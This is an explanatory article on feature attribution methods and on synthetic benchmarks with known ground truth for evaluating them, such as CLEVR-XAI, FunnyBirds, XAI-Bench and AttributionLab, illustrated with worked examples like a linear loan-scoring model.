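# Synthetic benchmarks as a tool for developing feature attribution methods

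## What is feature attribution, and why develop it against a known answer?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, the columns of a table or the letters of a DNA sequence. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the last decade, and these often give different numbers for the same output. On real data, nobody can say which numbers are right. A synthetic benchmark avoids this problem by using artificial data, an artificial model, or both, built so that the designer knows the correct attribution in advance.

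### A model with three features

Write the model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number, such as the score of one class. An attribution is then a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 0x_3,$$

where $x_1$ is income, $x_2$ is savings and $x_3$ is the last digit of the applicant's phone number, all in convenient units. An applicant with $x = (2, 1, 5)$ scores 8. The natural attribution is 6 for income, 2 for savings and 0 for the digit. Practitioners regularly debug linear models this way, by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

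Even here, the attribution depends on which reference input (most papers call it the baseline) the applicant is compared with. The split (6, 2, 0) explains the gap between this applicant and one who has zero of everything. The bank might prefer to compare with its average applicant, say $x' = (1, 3, 4)$, who scores 9. Then income contributes $3(2-1) = 3$, savings contribute $2(1-3) = -4$, and the total is $-1$, the gap between 8 and 9. Savings now count against the applicant, though both calculations are correct. If the average applicant's savings had been 1, the attribution for savings would have been zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that the same can happen with neural networks, where a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another reference.

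### The main families of methods

A neural network has no fixed coefficients to read off, and the families differ in what they put in the coefficients' place.

Gradient times input uses the slope of the model at the input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Computing the slope takes very little compute, but the slope at one point can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for moving the output from 0 to 1.

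Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the flat example, with a reference of 0, this gives 1. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Occlusion, which doesn't require gradients, replaces a feature or a patch of neighbouring pixels with its reference value and records the change in the model's output: $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$.

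LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, removes many random combinations of features and fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs. Let $z$ be a string of ones and zeros recording which features stayed, and $x_z$ the altered input. LIME minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\pi_x$ gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. With a linear $g$, its coefficients are the attributions. For images the features are patches of similar pixels ("superpixels"), and LIME removes one by greying it out.

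Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins, over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into the widely used SHAP methods. They also showed that for a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, coefficient times distance from the average, which is the bank's second calculation. When features are correlated, the meaning of "absent" becomes a serious choice in its own right.

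Class activation maps apply to image networks built from convolutional layers, which turn a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that sum each final grid $A_k$ and feed the sums to a linear output layer with weights $w_k^c$ for class $c$. The map

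$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c \, A_k(u,v)$$

then adds up over all positions to the score of the class, leaving aside any constant term. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to other convolutional networks by using averaged gradients as the weights. Both produce a blurry map that software then enlarges to the size of the picture.

The families of methods that apply to the loan model agree on it when they use the same reference, but they disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). The other methods' attributions for this example are easy to work out.

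| Method | Loan model, zero reference | Loan model, average applicant | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (6, 2, 0) | takes no reference | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (6, 2, 0) | (3, −4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (6, 2, 0) | (3, −4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (6, 2, 0) | (3, −4, 0) | (½, ½) |
| LIME without penalty | (6, 2, 0) | (3, −4, 0) | equal shares, size set by the weighting |

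Every entry in the last column is correct by its own method's definition. Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller feature, which sets the minimum. Shapley values split the credit because neither feature raises the output alone, and occlusion assigns the whole drop in output to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the first two methods "somewhat subjective".

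### Why real data has no answer key

Attribution methods disagree widely on real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then ran six methods on four real datasets. On news articles, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001, although LIME and a SHAP method reached 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they settle such conflicts in their own work. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method,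 or didn't know.

Some of this disagreement is the harmless kind in the table, and some may come from methods that are wrong. We can't tell the two apart using real data.

Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known answer, because a map can look right and have little to do with the model, or look wrong and describe the model accurately. The standard example of the first problem is guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards part of the signal on its way back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the method still produced visually similar maps, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

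A correct attribution map can also look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An annotator asked beforehand to mark the words that matter would have marked religious ones, and would then have counted a correct attribution as wrong. Boxes drawn around objects in photographs have the same problem, since a network may recognise a bird partly by its background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) concludes more generally that ground truth on real data is ill-defined, because the right explanation depends on what the network has learned, which nobody knows in advance.

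### Scores that need no answer key

Many researchers avoid the problem with removal-based scores, which delete features and watch the output. Sarpong and Commey set out the usual ones:

- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the $k$ features with the highest attributions. A large drop is good.
- Sufficiency is the drop when only those $k$ features remain. A small drop is good.
- Deletion removes features one after another, from the highest attribution down, and takes the area under the curve of outputs. A good attribution makes the curve fall early.
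- Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order. A good attribution makes the curve rise early.
- Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) masks the top-scoring features in every example, trains a fresh model on what is left, and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss after random masking.

For the loan applicant with a zero reference and $k = 1$, removing income lowers the score from 8 to 2, so comprehensiveness is 6. Keeping only income leaves a score of 6, so sufficiency is 2.

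The problem with the first four is that they query the model on inputs unlike any it saw in training, such as a photograph with a tenth of its pixels greyed out. As Sundararajan and colleagues observed, the score may drop simply because the input is unfamiliar, and then the drop doesn't measure how much the removed pixels mattered. The result also depends on whether those pixels are replaced with grey, blur or an average value.

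Retraining deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but it requires a new model for every level of masking, and the new model is not the one being explained. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that retraining can fail when features are highly correlated. If two columns carry nearly the same information, a retrained model can switch to the second when the first is masked, so accuracy barely drops even though the original model depended on the first.

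The $\min$ function shows a further limit. Removing either feature takes the output to 0, and so does keeping only one. Each of the four scores that leave the model unchanged is therefore the same for every attribution in the last column of the table. These scores can detect a bad ordering of features, but they can't be used here to judge how credit is divided between them.

### Ground truth from the data and ground truth from the model

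Anyone building a benchmark with a known answer has to specify what that answer describes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth. Data ground truth comes from how the labels arose, regardless of what the trained model does, while model ground truth comes from what the model under test computes.

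Suppose the bank's past decisions depended only on income and savings, but the phone digit happened to correlate with income in its records, and a network learned to use the digit. Income is then important under data ground truth, and the digit is important under model ground truth. A method that reports the digit describes the network correctly, but a benchmark built on data ground truth will mark it wrong.

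Data ground truth is the easier one to get, because the designer only has to control the generator, the program that produces the examples. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a software package that adds a class-specific pattern to a background signal in a time series and records where the pattern sits. The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a paper on a new method for tabular data, includes a generator whose labels depend on 5 of 20 features. The correct attribution comes from the generator's weights, while the methods being tested explain a trained network. Scoring excludes examples that the network misclassified, which removes the most obvious mismatches between network and generator, but the network can still classify an example correctly by a different computation from the generator's.

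Model ground truth is valid even for a poor model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtain it by changing one component of the input while holding the others fixed and recording the change in output. Their time-series classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63, but the ground truth still correctly described its behaviour, including its errors.

This kind of answer also favors some methods over others. The intervention is the occlusion formula again, so on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ the correct answer would be (1, 1) and Shapley values would count as wrong. On their tabular data, the researchers lowered each feature by a hundredth of its range, which comes close to measuring a slope. The plain gradient then had a similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to the ground truth, against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients. That gap probably comes more from how the researchers defined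 the answer than from any fault in Integrated Gradients.

### Ranking methods and repairing them

Most published benchmarks are designed to rank finished methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, scored nine methods. Such a study produces a table that helps users choose a method, so the test cases should resemble the users' own data. A method's average score over many cases is then a sensible summary.

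A developer building a method needs to learn why it fails. Sundararajan and colleagues explained that this is hard on real data because every empirical test they could think of could not separate artifacts of altering the input from problems with the model or the method. They turned to axioms instead, which narrowed the choice of methods. But completeness holds for any path from the reference to the input, and none of their axioms specifies which reference to use.

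Their one-variable ReLU function shows how a known answer helps. The only feature must get some credit because the output changed, but gradient times input gives it none. The fault must be in the method, since the model is a single line of algebra and no one has altered any data. The flat stretch of the function shows where the method fails and suggests a fix, which is to collect slopes along the path from the reference. A test case for development can be this small and unrealistic, provided that it isolates one cause. Unlike a ranking test, it is reused after every change, so the developer may end up fitting the method to it.

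Liu and colleagues argue on practical grounds for developing attribution methods on synthetic data first. They accept that explanations are for people to judge, ideally in human studies. But developers need some measure before that stage, and the usual measures are hard to compute on real data. For instance, checking a method against exact Shapley values requires the model's expected output given each possible subset of the features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and for most of them a real dataset contains few or no matching examples. With synthetic data, the designer can specify the distribution and compute those expectations exactly.

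The designer can also vary one property at a time. Common SHAP methods assume that features are independent, so a developer can gradually raise the correlation between features and see where the attributions start to go wrong. Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench, a library of datasets for such experiments. They argue for testing on synthetic data before running human trials, which are still needed. A perfect score on the benchmark can show that a program computes Shapley values accurately, but testing whether those values help loan officers requires trials with loan officers.

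## How can a designer fix the answer through the data?

A designer who controls the data can make one part of each input determine the label, and then expect a good attribution to highlight that part. The constructions below differ mainly in how much they assume about the trained model. For example, CLEVR-XAI assumes that an accurate network relies on the right object, while FunnyBirds measures how each part affects the network's output.

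### Planting the object that answers a question

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses a program that renders simple solids on a grey floor. Each image has 3 to 10 objects at random positions, which vary in colour, size, material and shape. The program also writes questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and discards any whose description doesn't fit exactly one object. It then renders the scene again with the lights off and each object in a different flat colour, to identify the sphere's pixels, which are the ground truth. A question about a different object in the same image has a different ground truth, so a method can't do well by highlighting everything conspicuous.

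The benchmark has 10,000 images and 39,761 of these simple questions. The researchers trained a Relation Network, a model that answers questions about images, on the older CLEVR dataset, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For those correctly answered questions, they measured what share of each method's attribution fell on the target object. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution, reached 0.85. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71, and gradient times input reached 0.43.

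These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each method's settings using the same masks, which a user with real photographs would not have. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of reference image raised the score from 0.27 with a black image to 0.71 with one in the average colour of the training images.

For another 100,000 questions, which involve several objects, the ground truth is partly a convention. If the question is how many objects are left of the grey cube, the relevant pixels could be those of the cube alone, the cube and the objects counted, or everything examined to reach the answer. Arras and colleagues found no unique definition and supplied three masks of increasing size.

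For simple questions, the benchmark still assumes that the network looks at the target object to find the answer. Samek told the Berlin research institute BIFOLD that "we know exactly what the model has to look at to answer the question". The researchers tested this assumption with questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour. Restricting the benchmark to those questions raised the scores of the three best methods by at most 0.02, which suggests that the network looks at the target for other questions too. But this check relies on the attribution methods that the benchmark is supposed to judge. Changing the sphere's material and seeing whether the answer changes would be a more direct test.

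### Making the planted change the only clue

Other designers start from real photographs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut out objects such as dogs and backpacks and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten object classes with ten scene classes. They trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly. A sound method should therefore give the pasted dog more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. BAM doesn't specify how much more, so its ground truth is a comparison between two models.

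Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They pasted dogs into every image of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a scene network each time. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. Once seven or more classes had dogs, removing the dog made almost no difference to accuracy.

The 78% is a problem for anyone who wants an absolute answer. Although the dog identified the bamboo forest perfectly in that training set, the network had also learned the bamboo and still recognised most bamboo forests without the dog.

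Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by spoiling the original clues. Their procedure for a task with two classes has three steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. No model that uses only the original content can now expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ this is a coin toss.
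2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every positive image.
3. Train a network and look at its test accuracy. If it is clearly above the limit, the network must be using the watermark.

The argument allows for luck on a finite test set. If $p^*$ is the limit and $N$ the number of test images, a model without access to the watermark gets at least $m$ images right with probability at most

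$$\sum_{n=m}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

For 200 test images, a limit of 0.5 and an accuracy of 95%, this is below $10^{-43}$.

The region that counts as correct must include every place where the designer might have made a change. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so an attribution there is correct even though no watermark is there. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere in the two regions, and criticise earlier benchmarks, including BAM, for overlooking this possibility.

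In one study, researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels at random, then altered the images according to label with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Since only the alterations could predict the labels, nearly all the attribution for these networks should fall inside the altered region. When that region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with about 40% for a random map.

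The same method works on text. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Some researchers read a network's attention weights as attributions. A network that classified over 97% of the reviews correctly gave 8.6% of its attention weight to the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

The guarantee applies only to a strange task in which the photograph's original content doesn't help predict the label. When $r$ is above 0.5, that content has some predictive value, and a range of attributions becomes acceptable. For a near-perfect network with $r = 0.8$, using the Shapley formula to divide the accuracy above chance gives the altered region at least 70% of the credit.

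### Sampling from a known distribution

XAI-Bench, the library that Liu and colleagues released, doesn't require the model to use any particular feature. The designer specifies the distribution of the features, and the ground truth is the Shapley values of whatever model comes out of training. This requires the model's expected output when it knows some features and not others. For Gaussian features there is a formula. Put the unknown features in group 1 and the known ones in group 2, and split the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ accordingly. Given that $X_2 = x_2$, the unknown features are again Gaussian, with

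$$\mu^* = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2 - \mu_2), \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}.$$

If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the best guess for one is $\rho$ times the other, and the remaining variance is $1 - \rho^2$.

Take the loan model without the phone digit, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, with both features on this scale, $\rho = 0.5$ and an applicant at $(2, 1)$. The expected outputs are:

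- 0 if the model knows neither feature;
- $3 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot (0.5 \cdot 2) = 8$ if it knows only income;
- $3 \cdot (0.5 \cdot 1) + 2 \cdot 1 = 3.5$ if it knows only savings;
- 8 if it knows both.

Income adds 8 when it is added first and 4.5 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.25. Savings add 3.5 when added first and 0 when added second, which averages to 1.75. With $\rho = 0$, the same calculation gives 6 for income and 2 for savings. For a neural network, the designer draws many samples from the conditional distribution and averages the network's outputs, because the network may be nonlinear and its output at the average input may then differ from its average output.

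Liu and colleagues used this to test a small neural network on features with a correlation of 0.5. The output of SHAPR, a SHAP variant for dependent features, had a correlation of 0.93 with the true Shapley values, compared with 0.81 for standard SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. They also imitated real data by generating Gaussian features with the same covariances as 11 measured properties of wines and taking quality ratings from the most similar real wines.

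The ground truth here describes the model, so it remains valid even if the network ignores a useful column. But the designer has to accept this version of the Shapley value as the definition of a correct attribution, including how it divides credit between correlated features.

### Removing a part and measuring the output

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) also takes its answer from the trained model, but uses images. Its cartoon birds have interchangeable parts: 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 were chosen at random as the species. For each test image, the program renders the same scene again with one part removed at a time. A part's importance is the drop in the network's score for the species when that part is missing. This is a form of occlusion in which the removed part is replaced by what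 would really be behind it, instead of a grey patch.

A bird without a beak would still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds, so the designers removed between zero and five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. Because an incomplete bird may fit several species, the network learned to treat all of them as equally valid answers. This training probably also helps the network learn individual parts such as the eyes, which are sometimes the only part it sees.

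Hesse and colleagues added up each method's attribution within each part and compared the resulting order of the parts with the measured order. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, a standard image network, had a rank correlation of only about 0.18. The best result was about 0.58, for RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and averages them, weighted by the model's output. (The paper reports these as 0.59 and 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation.) LIME scored zero only because the researchers had reduced its output to important and unimportant regions, without an order. The methods were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

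Measuring one part at a time assumes that the parts act separately. If either the tail or the wings alone would identify the bird, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an importance of zero. The researchers acknowledge that a real network may not treat each part individually, but defend the assumption as a simplification that most attribution maps share.

### The removal approach beyond colour pictures

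Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the removal approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the FunnyBirds pictures into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour, leaving 47. A ResNet-50 reached an F1 score of 0.89 on the silhouettes. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from a fixed centre, producing up to 1,251 values per bird. To find the effect of the tail, they removed it from the picture and traced the outline again. The mediocre time-series classifier mentioned earlier was MultiRocket with a linear output layer.

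The table has three features, each of which moves in steps of one hundredth. A row is positive if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

A network with three layers of 128 neurons learned this rule from about 4 million rows and reached an F1 score of 0.98. The ground truth comes from the one-step drop described earlier, which probably favours the plain gradient.

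The researchers tested nine methods, but only LIME and KernelSHAP on all three kinds of data. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets. Among the others, DeepLIFT compares neuron activations with those for a reference input, two versions of T-SHAP compute Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE fits simple decision rules around an input. In the table below, similarity is the overlap between the attribution and the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match. AUC measures how well an attribution map separates important pixels from randomly drawn ones, where 0.5 is chance.

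| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Table, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, window | – | – | 0.42 | – |
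| T-SHAP, ROI | – | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.78 |

LIME ranks last on silhouettes by one measure and first by the other. It works with patches that follow the bird's outline, so it gives little weight to the empty background, but it doesn't divide the credit correctly among the parts. The differences in similarity on silhouettes are too small to rank the methods, because the three gradient methods' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.43 across images. KernelSHAP probably performed so poorly on time series because it was set up to treat every time step as a separate feature.

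Removing a part also has more side effects here than in the original. The researchers remove a part from a silhouette by setting its pixels to the background value, so removing a wing that overlaps the body can leave a wing-shaped hole. Removing the tail shortens the bird's outline, so later values may shift along the series even with a fixed centre. Some of the measured effect could come from these side effects.

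### Why accuracy alone doesn't settle the answer

The main objection to fixing the answer through the data is that many models can fit the same data equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If a designer plants two features and either is enough to predict the label, a network can reach full accuracy using only one of them. An attribution method that correctly assigns no importance to the other will then get a lower score.

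In some published benchmarks, more than one set of features is enough to identify the class, so the designer can't be sure which set a network uses. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the class and only the background counted as correct. A network trained on those images was highly accurate when shown either the background or the animal alone. In FunnyBirds, 50 species are drawn at random, and about 96% of them differ from every other species in more than the eyes. A network could therefore ignore the eyes and lose very little accuracy on birds with all their parts. Hesse and colleagues allow for this in one of their scores by finding every set of parts that is enough to identify the species, then comparing the attribution with the closest set. This avoids penalizing a correct method, but it may reward a method that highlights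 a sufficient set the network doesn't use.

Some designers have assumed the opposite. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) drew images with up to two each of circles, squares and crosses, and computed labels from weighted counts of the shapes. They argued that a network which estimates this function correctly must have learned the weights. This is largely right when the label is numerical and the counts vary independently, because if the network is accurate for every combination of counts, adding a circle must change its output by the right amount.

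The argument fails for their yes-or-no label. The rule adds 1 for each shape of one kind, say circles, and subtracts 0.5 for each shape of another, say squares. The label is "yes" if the total is at least zero. With at most two of each shape, the label is "no" only when there is a square and no circle. Subtracting 0.1 per square would give the same labels. A network with perfect accuracy may therefore have learned either weight, or something else entirely, but only 0.5 counts as correct in the benchmark.

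### Checking the model with paired inputs

Designers usually answer this objection by testing the network before using it as a benchmark. Their program generates pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, records the change in output, and discards networks that don't respond as intended.

Suppose that positive images have a square and a circle, negative images have neither, and the designer wants both shapes to count equally. The training set also includes images with a single shape, labelled by coin toss, so that such images won't be unfamiliar later. Four networks classify all the unambiguous images correctly. They give these scores, where a positive number means the positive class:

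| Network | Both shapes | Square removed | Circle removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, uses the square | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| B, uses the circle | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| C, adds the two | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| D, needs either one | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The designer can tell the four networks apart using the pairs, but not by accuracy, because any guess about a coin toss is right half the time. Removing the square lowers the score by 8 in network A, 0 in B and 4 in C, and removing the circle lowers it by 0, 8 and 4. Only C behaves as intended. If the designer had kept A and counted both shapes as correct, a method that gave the square all the credit would have been scored as half wrong, even though it described the network correctly.

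Testing one change at a time can miss features that a network uses. In Network D, removing either shape alone has no effect, which suggests that the network uses neither, but removing both lowers the score by 8. The designer can test all four combinations of two features. Five bird parts have 32 combinations, which is still manageable, but each additional feature doubles the number.

Scores will vary between images, so the designer needs a rule for deciding whether a network passes. The designer could generate 500 pairs per shape and require the score to drop by between 3 and 5 in at least 95% of them. The rule also needs to limit how much the score can move after changes that should not matter, such as adding a grey triangle. Hesse and colleagues treat a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%. Network A fails, but the designer can still use it by changing its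 ground truth to the square alone, since the pairs have shown what it responds to.

Even for network C, the check doesn't show which pixels of the square the network uses. The network may respond to one corner, two edges or the whole filled area, and removing the square eliminates all of these at once. An attribution concentrated on one corner could be right but still lose points under a score that requires coverage of the entire square. The network may also respond to the contrast just outside the square's edge, which is why Hesse and colleagues widened their part masks slightly before adding up the attribution. If the background noise is correlated, as in the XAI-TRIS benchmark, even distant pixels may help the network cancel noise inside the square.

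The designer can try smaller changes, such as removing one corner of a square, but this creates a new shape, which the network may handle differently from ordinary squares. To know the answer for each pixel, the designer has to control the network's computation as well as its data, as AttributionLab does by setting the weights by hand.

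## How can a designer fix the answer through the model?

A designer who sets a network's weights by hand knows which features it uses, because they have specified every step of its computation. If no chain of nonzero weights connects a feature to the output, the feature can't affect the output.

A designer can never be entirely sure which features a trained network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when shown only the edge objects. With only the central objects, its accuracy was 50%, so it must have put both in the same class. More training images, with the objects in varied positions, might have prevented the network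 from relying on the edge objects.

### A network that recognises the number 5

Zhang and colleagues' hand-built networks start from a unit that outputs 1 for every whole number above $i$ and 0 for all others:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big).$$

Above $i$, the two inner terms differ by exactly 1, and otherwise both are zero. Subtracting one such step from another leaves a single number $N$:

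$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For $N = 5$ this gives:

| $x$ | $I_{>4}(x)$ | $I_{>5}(x)$ | $I_5(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output rises linearly from 0 at input 4 to 1 at input 5, then falls linearly back to 0 at input 6. Even this small network is hard for some methods. At input 5, the slope is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so gradient times input gives 5 or −5 depending on how the software treats the corner. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives 1, the full change in output.

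### From numbers to colours and counts

A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. To detect the colour $(R, G, B)$, the network combines three number detectors:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

The detector outputs 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Further convolutional layers count the pixels of that colour by adding up the detector's output over the image. Setting all their weights to 1 is simplest, but trained networks don't look like that, so the researchers also built a version with uneven weights. In this version, each filter $i$ gives position $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, and the next layer combines the filters with weights $m_i$, chosen so that $\sum_i w_{ij} m_i = 1$ at every position. For example, with two filters and $m_i = 0.5$, a matching pixel with weights of 0.3 and 1.7 still counts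 once.

In the main task, each image has four patches on a dark grey background, $(20, 20, 20)$. About half the pixels in each patch have the patch's colour, and the rest match the background. The label is the colour with the most pixels. The network's class scores are the four counts, and a softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, so pixels of the other colours lower the winning colour's probability. The ground truth is therefore +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of another colour, and 0 for the background.

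The weights determine the signs, but the equal sizes are partly a convention. Every coloured pixel changes the count for its colour by 1, yet after the softmax, a pixel of the runner-up colour lowers the winner's probability more than a pixel of the rarest colour does.

The researchers also wanted the network to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks often do. They added channels that switch on for any colour other than the targets and the background, and connected these channels to the counters at random. A black pixel can therefore disturb every count, even though it looks almost the same as the background.

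### Which methods pass

Zhang and colleagues scale each attribution map so that its values lie between −1 and 1. If $a_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$ and $g_j$ its ground truth, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

The score is F1, $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. Suppose 4 of 10 pixels are relevant, and a method assigns them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and assigns 0.25 to each of the other six. Precision and recall are both 2.5/4, so F1 is 0.625. The researchers set the pass mark at 0.5 without giving a particular reason. A map with the same value everywhere would pass whenever more than a third of the pixels are relevant.

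| Method and setting | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, black reference | fails |
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, true background | passes |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segmentation | fails |
| LIME, Quickshift segmentation | passes, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME, Segment Anything | passes, also at 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP, ignoring signs | passes |
| DeepSHAP, positive or negative pixels only | fails |
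| Grad-CAM, positive pixels only | passes |

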